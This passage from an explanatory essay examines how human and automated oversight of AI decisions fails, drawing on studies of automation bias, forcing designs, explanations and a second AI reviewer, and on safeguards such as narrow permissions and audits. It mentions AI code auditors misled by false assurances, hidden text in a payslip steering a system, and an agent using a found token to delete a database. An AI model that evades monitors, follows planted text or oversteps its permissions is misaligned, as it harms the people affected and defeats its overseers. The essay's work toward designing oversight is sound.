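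Green would replace this approach with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the algorithm could be adopted only with democratic approval. Under the present approach, critics often have to prove that the oversight failed after the harm has occurred.

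The second step of the argument is well supported, since reviewers in many experiments missed a large share of errors. The fourth is harder to establish because it depends on what an agency would have done if it couldn't promise human review. It might have abandoned the system or used it without any review. Green's remedy also has a drawback. If clerks without the system wrongly refuse 80 families in every 1,000, they will keep doing so during a year spent gathering evidence and seeking approval. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces.

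The AI Act requires only part of what Green proposes. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies will have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and describe how humans will oversee it, but they won't have to show that the overseers catch errors.

### Other reasons to keep a person involved

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two purposes of human review in the research literature besides catching errors. Review can make a person accountable where the machine can't be, and it can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances into the decision. A mother who has just lost her job may want someone to hear why last month's payslip is misleading, and she has a reasonable claim to that even if the listener is no more accurate than the software. The article concludes that the Act recognises these purposes but only partly puts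 them into practice.

Appeals also avoid some of the problems of routine checking. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 families, 20 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused families appeal, along with 2% of the others, the appeals officer receives about 30 files, and a third of them contain an error. A clerk checking every refusal would find an error in only one file in 50. The appeals officer has far fewer files to read, expects to find mistakes, and has a family pointing out what is wrong. But the other ten wrongly refused families never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or assume the computer is right, so appeals can't replace checks before the money stops.

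Defenders of human review can also answer that an office can design it well and test it. They are right, and Green's proposal allows human oversight when there is evidence that it works. The disagreement is about what should happen when there is no such evidence. Green's position is stronger for decisions that could make a family lose its home, where a promise to review each case shouldn't be enough, than for the right to appeal to a person, which is worth having even before anyone has measured how many errors it corrects.

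### The moral crumple zone

The last step in Green's argument resembles the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, a person absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", a phrase quoted in the print edition of the EDPS report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

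In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. Its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American crash investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a long, monotonous watch, the kind of task people do badly.

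Suppose the benefits office hires a reviewer and gives her 30 seconds for each refusal that its system recommends. She must review 900 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, 18 of them would wrongly refuse a family. Reading the payslip and comparing it with the legal limit takes two minutes, so she does not have time to do this for every file.

She doesn't have time to check every file. If she reads 225 of them properly and approves the rest unread, she will see four or five of the 18 wrong refusals and approve the other 13 or 14. If she insists on reading each file properly, she will finish only a quarter of her work and probably lose her job. Nor can she check only the suspicious files, because the mistyped income limit produces refusals that look ordinary.

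One of the families she refuses is evicted, and a newspaper reports it. The office finds her name beside the approval in its log, announces that a trained officer had reviewed the case, and dismisses her. The statement is accurate, but the next reviewer will also have 30 seconds per file and will miss about as many errors. The office hired one reviewer for work that needed four, since properly checking 900 files a day would take 30 hours.

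The log that Article 26 requires could help the overseer if it shows how long each file was open and how many she had to finish. It could also be the main evidence against her if investigators look only at whose name is on the approval. The EDPS warns organisations not to use human oversight as a fallback for assigning responsibility when a system fails, but its report isn't binding.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time, information and authority to catch an error and didn't try. The New York lawyers, for example, could have looked up the invented cases they cited. The reviewer at the benefits office had the authority, and perhaps the information, but her manager decided how much time she got.

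## What improves human checking, and what limits harm when it fails

Hiring three more reviewers is the simplest way to help the reviewer who had 30 seconds per file, but most offices will look for something cheaper, such as a new screen layout, a warning light, a training course or a second AI system. Researchers have tested several of these with mixed results, partly because a design that makes people reject wrong advice can also make them reject right advice.

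Suppose a remedy raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by two points when the advice is right. If 20% of the advice is wrong, the remedy raises average accuracy by 2.4 points. If only 2% is wrong, it lowers average accuracy by about 1.6 points. A remedy that does well in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore make a system that is rarely wrong slightly less useful, unless the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes. A remedy also has to be quick and tolerable enough for people to keep using it.

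### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The simple designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

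| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Average accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people got about 67% of answers right with forcing and 72% without it. This difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves average accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong.

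The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply having to wait.

People found the forcing designs more complicated, but on average they liked and trusted them only slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance. But people caught the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by surveying users could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

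Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that group's share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and substitute) from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by a similar amount on the ingredient alone. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly liked the forcing designs less.

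Yan (2026) reports in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* that deciding first also helped trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

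When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own answer first had 1.9 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had not. If 40% of the others answered correctly, about 56% of those who decided first would. When the advice was right, the odds for those who decided first were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. If 80% of the others answered correctly, about 77% of those who decided first would, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 82%. Deciding first could therefore lower accuracy by several points when the advice is right, and with a system that is usually right, that loss could outweigh the benefit.

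Evidence from other experiments on correct advice is also uncertain. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. In the first, people seemed to do better if they saw correct AI support before judging, but in the larger second experiment the difference was not statistically significant.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used a system with a more realistic error rate of 7.5%. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For half the pairs the AI's answer appeared automatically, and for the other half people had to ask for it, which they did 27% of the time. Having to ask didn't change overall accuracy. It made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, and may have made them more accurate when it was wrong, but the experiment had too few of these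 pairs to be sure.

Forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users considered it more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked less well.

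Deciding first also uses up much of the time that the office bought the system to save. A clerk who works out every claim before seeing the recommendation still does all the old work, and then has to read the recommendation too. Deciding first may be worthwhile for a decision that could make a family homeless, but not for a routine change of address.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation should help people notice when a machine is wrong, but it can also make them trust the machine more. People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

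In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Five experiments with 731 people tested this by asking them to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and in some versions it highlighted a path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes, where finding the way unaided took much more effort. Written directions ("left, left, up") did no better than no explanation, probably because following them was tedious. People accepted fewer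 wrong suggestions when they earned more for a right answer.

The same reasoning applies to the clerk whose check saves €7 on average but takes €10 worth of time. The check becomes worth doing if the screen shows the income line from the payslip next to the limit in the statute, and this cuts the time to €2 worth. A paragraph of reasons would save far less time, because the clerk would still have to look up both numbers.

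But the results of the maze experiments may not carry over to written arguments. Every wrong explanation in those experiments contained a visible mistake, while a language model's reasons for a wrong answer may not.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a description and one or more scans, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

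| Output | First diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, likeliest first | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

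The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation, as well as the diagnosis, was right. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list of five, but only as often as those who saw a plain answer. The list did worse perhaps because it seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else.

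Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because the model got more cases right when it reasoned this way. The benefit remained after adjusting statistically for the model's correctness. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format could make the most difference. Because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always on the same cases, the experiment provides stronger evidence of the danger of long lists than of the value of reasoning.

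### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning can direct a reviewer's limited attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this group got an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other models from different families.

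Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But an average over all six cases can't show whether the warnings also made some doctors doubt correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

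The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in a hospital. A person chose them, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same mistakes. An error ChatGPT made on its own might come from textbooks and websites that many models learned from. The other models could then agree with it, and the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

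Simpler confidence signals have helped less. Telling people when the AI was unsure made no measurable difference in the meal experiment. Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier face-matching studies in which similarity scores did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, information about the machine's confidence improved neither accuracy nor speed. Other research found that graded alarms helped people who were doing a second task at the same time, perhaps because they had less time to check for themselves.

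A confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. A system that refuses an applicant because an income of €2,150 exceeds a mistyped limit of €2,040 is likely to give a high score, because the comparison is simple and the mistake is in the limit. A clerk who checked only the low-confidence files would approve all such refusals.

### Training, rotation and planted errors

Evidence on whether training helps is limited. Every doctor in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken AI training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Even without AI, training people about bias has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals taught about their own biases made fewer errors when diagnosing bipolar disorder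 in children from written cases. In another study, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice on a chatbot. It notes that research on such courses is still limited. Practice on a system's known mistakes seems more promising than a general warning about automation bias, because the person checking learns what to look for.

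Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people out of oversight work, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice without AI, though they don't present these as tested remedies. Breaks helped in Mackworth's clock test, which gives rotation some indirect support. But the testers who missed most of an AI agent's dangerous commands did so even when fresh, so rest would not have been enough for them.

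Planting errors means adding wrong recommendations to a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches. The resulting catch rate is only a rough estimate unless the office plants many errors. If reviewers catch 18 of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If they catch 180 of 300, the range narrows to 54% to 65%.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, because people doing visual searches find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and the office adds four planted errors for every 100 real files, reviewers will see an error about once in every 21 files. The higher rate should help if checking AI advice resembles visual search.

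The method takes little time, adding about 4% more files in this example, but it has risks. If a clerk approves a planted refusal, the software must cancel it before the family receives a letter. Clerks may get better at spotting planted errors but not real ones, particularly if the planted ones are obvious. If managers punish missed errors, clerks may protect themselves by rejecting more correct recommendations. An office that plants errors should therefore also count the correct recommendations that clerks reject.

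### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system can read all 900 of the day's files without getting tired, but it can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the benefits system makes 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and the reviewing system catches 90% of the errors that it doesn't share:

| Source of the 20 errors | Shared by both systems | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
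| Scattered misreadings of payslips | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Half from misreadings, half from a wrong income limit that both systems receive | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| All from the wrong limit | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the second system adds nothing and may do harm if the clerk treats the two systems' agreement as a reason not to check. Using a second model from a different company wouldn't help, because both models would still receive the wrong limit. The reviewing system needs different information, such as the statute and the original payslips instead of the first system's instructions and summary.

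An AI reviewer may be given the right information and still not use it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested how language models check code for security weaknesses when they also receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies performed a total of 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

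The researchers falsified some of the notes in two ways. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained a safety check that was missing. A false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked a check it had. In both cases, the model could find the truth by reading the code.

False assurances misled the models much more easily than false alarms did. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the share of weaknesses that models found by up to 19 percentage points, and from 75% to 64% for one model, deepseek-chat. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted both kinds about equally often (79% and 76%),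 so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't verify it unless asked.

This resembles a person's error of omission. An AI reviewer at the benefits office might investigate a note saying "income not confirmed" but accept one saying "income confirmed". Attackers can exploit this. Liu and Gao cite research in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real weaknesses from automated reviewers.

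Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when the assurances were false from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Having the model check every claim in a separate step and then showing it which claims the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the assurances were true. A second model gained six points with false assurances and lost five with true ones, and both changes could be chance. The extra step doubled the number of calls to the model.

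The study covered only single functions in two programming languages and included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger models might defer less. Its advice to check a tool's reassurances separately is still sensible, since human and automated reviewers both missed the caching bug in Claude Code.

### Limits that don't depend on noticing the error

All these remedies are meant to help a person or a system notice a wrong answer in time. An organisation can also limit the harm from errors that nobody notices.

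Narrow permissions are the most direct way to limit harm when human checking fails. If the benefits system can write a recommendation but can't stop a payment, change the income limit or delete a record, neither a bug nor an attacker can make it do those things. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token its agent found had worked only for web addresses. But narrow permissions don't make the permitted actions safe. Text hidden in a payslip could still lead to a wrong recommendation, which the system is allowed to write, and a clerk with authority to stop payments could act on it.

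Making actions reversible gives people time to discover a mistake, but the cost varies widely. Delaying the deletion of a storage volume by 48 hours costs almost nothing. Suppose, however, that the benefits office refuses 1,000 families in a month, 20 of them wrongly, and each wrong refusal costs a family €5,000. If the office paid every refused family €600 for one more month, it would spend €588,000 on families who don't qualify, to prevent at most €100,000 of losses. If it continued payments only for families who appealed, and these were ten wrongly refused families and 20 others, it would spend €12,000 on families who don't qualify and could prevent €50,000 of losses. Some harms can't be reversed, such as those from a leaked medical file or a missile strike.

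A staged release uses a new system on a few cases first. Suppose the office normally refuses 10% of renewals, and the mistyped limit makes it wrongly refuse another 5%. In a first batch of 400, the office would expect about 40 refusals, give or take six or so by chance, but would get about 60. A manager could see that something was wrong even if no one had noticed a mistake in any single file. About 20 families would be wrongly refused, compared with about 500 if the office had started with 10,000 renewals.

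Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight. People look at a system's results over days or weeks and then change the system or the work around it, whereas in real-time oversight they correct single outputs. The two need different people and different information. A clerk checking one family's file can catch a misread payslip that wouldn't show in a manager's monthly totals, but can't see from that file that refusals have jumped.

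A short trial would miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. The office would also learn little from it about over-reliance, which can grow with use.

Logs can limit how far a harm spreads, though they don't prevent the first one. If the log records the income limit used for each decision, the office can find every affected family within minutes of discovering the typing error. Without that record, it would have to reopen thousands of files or wait for people to complain. Detailed logs also contain private information, so an office needs to protect and eventually delete them.

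Random audits still need careful people, but far fewer of them. An auditor can work from the original papers and the statute and reach a decision before seeing the recommendation. Doing this for all 10,000 claims in a month would take too long, but 200 claims at five minutes each take about 17 hours. A simple random sample can still miss a problem in a small group. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, only about ten of the 200 files will be theirs, so the office should draw a separate sample for them.

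Reviewers may also prefer to check fewer cases more thoroughly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline answers or mistakes the system seemed likely to make. The researchers studied how participants experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. An office could choose some files by risk and add others at random to catch mistakes that look ordinary.

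| Measure | Programming error | Misuse | Over-reliance | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A faulty agent can damage less | A hijacked agent or stolen token can do less | A careless approval can do less damage | Harm from actions that the system or its user is allowed to take |
| Reversible actions | The office can restore records and payments | Owners can recover from sabotage if the attacker can't reach the backups | People have time to correct a decision they approved too quickly | Leaks, injuries and deaths; mistakes that nobody discovers in time |
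| Staged release | Common faults appear while few people are affected | Little help, because an attacker can wait for the full release | Little help, because reliance may grow later | Rare faults and gradual changes |
| Logs | The office can find everyone affected | Investigators can trace what an attacker did | Managers can see how little time reviewers had | Everything until somebody reads them |
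| Random audits | Auditors can find a fault that makes wrong decisions look ordinary | Auditors can find forged papers if they confirm them with an outside source | The office learns how many wrong decisions its clerks approve | Rare errors, and small groups without their own sample |
| Appeal | Affected people can point out the fault | Victims of impersonation can contest a decision | Somebody new looks at the original papers | People who don't appeal, and forged claims that the office paid |

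An appeal corrects one decision, but it can also reveal a fault that affected many others. If three families win their appeals because the system used the wrong income limit, the office can correct the limit, use the log to find every family refused on the same ground, and restart their payments. It shouldn't wait for the other families to complain.
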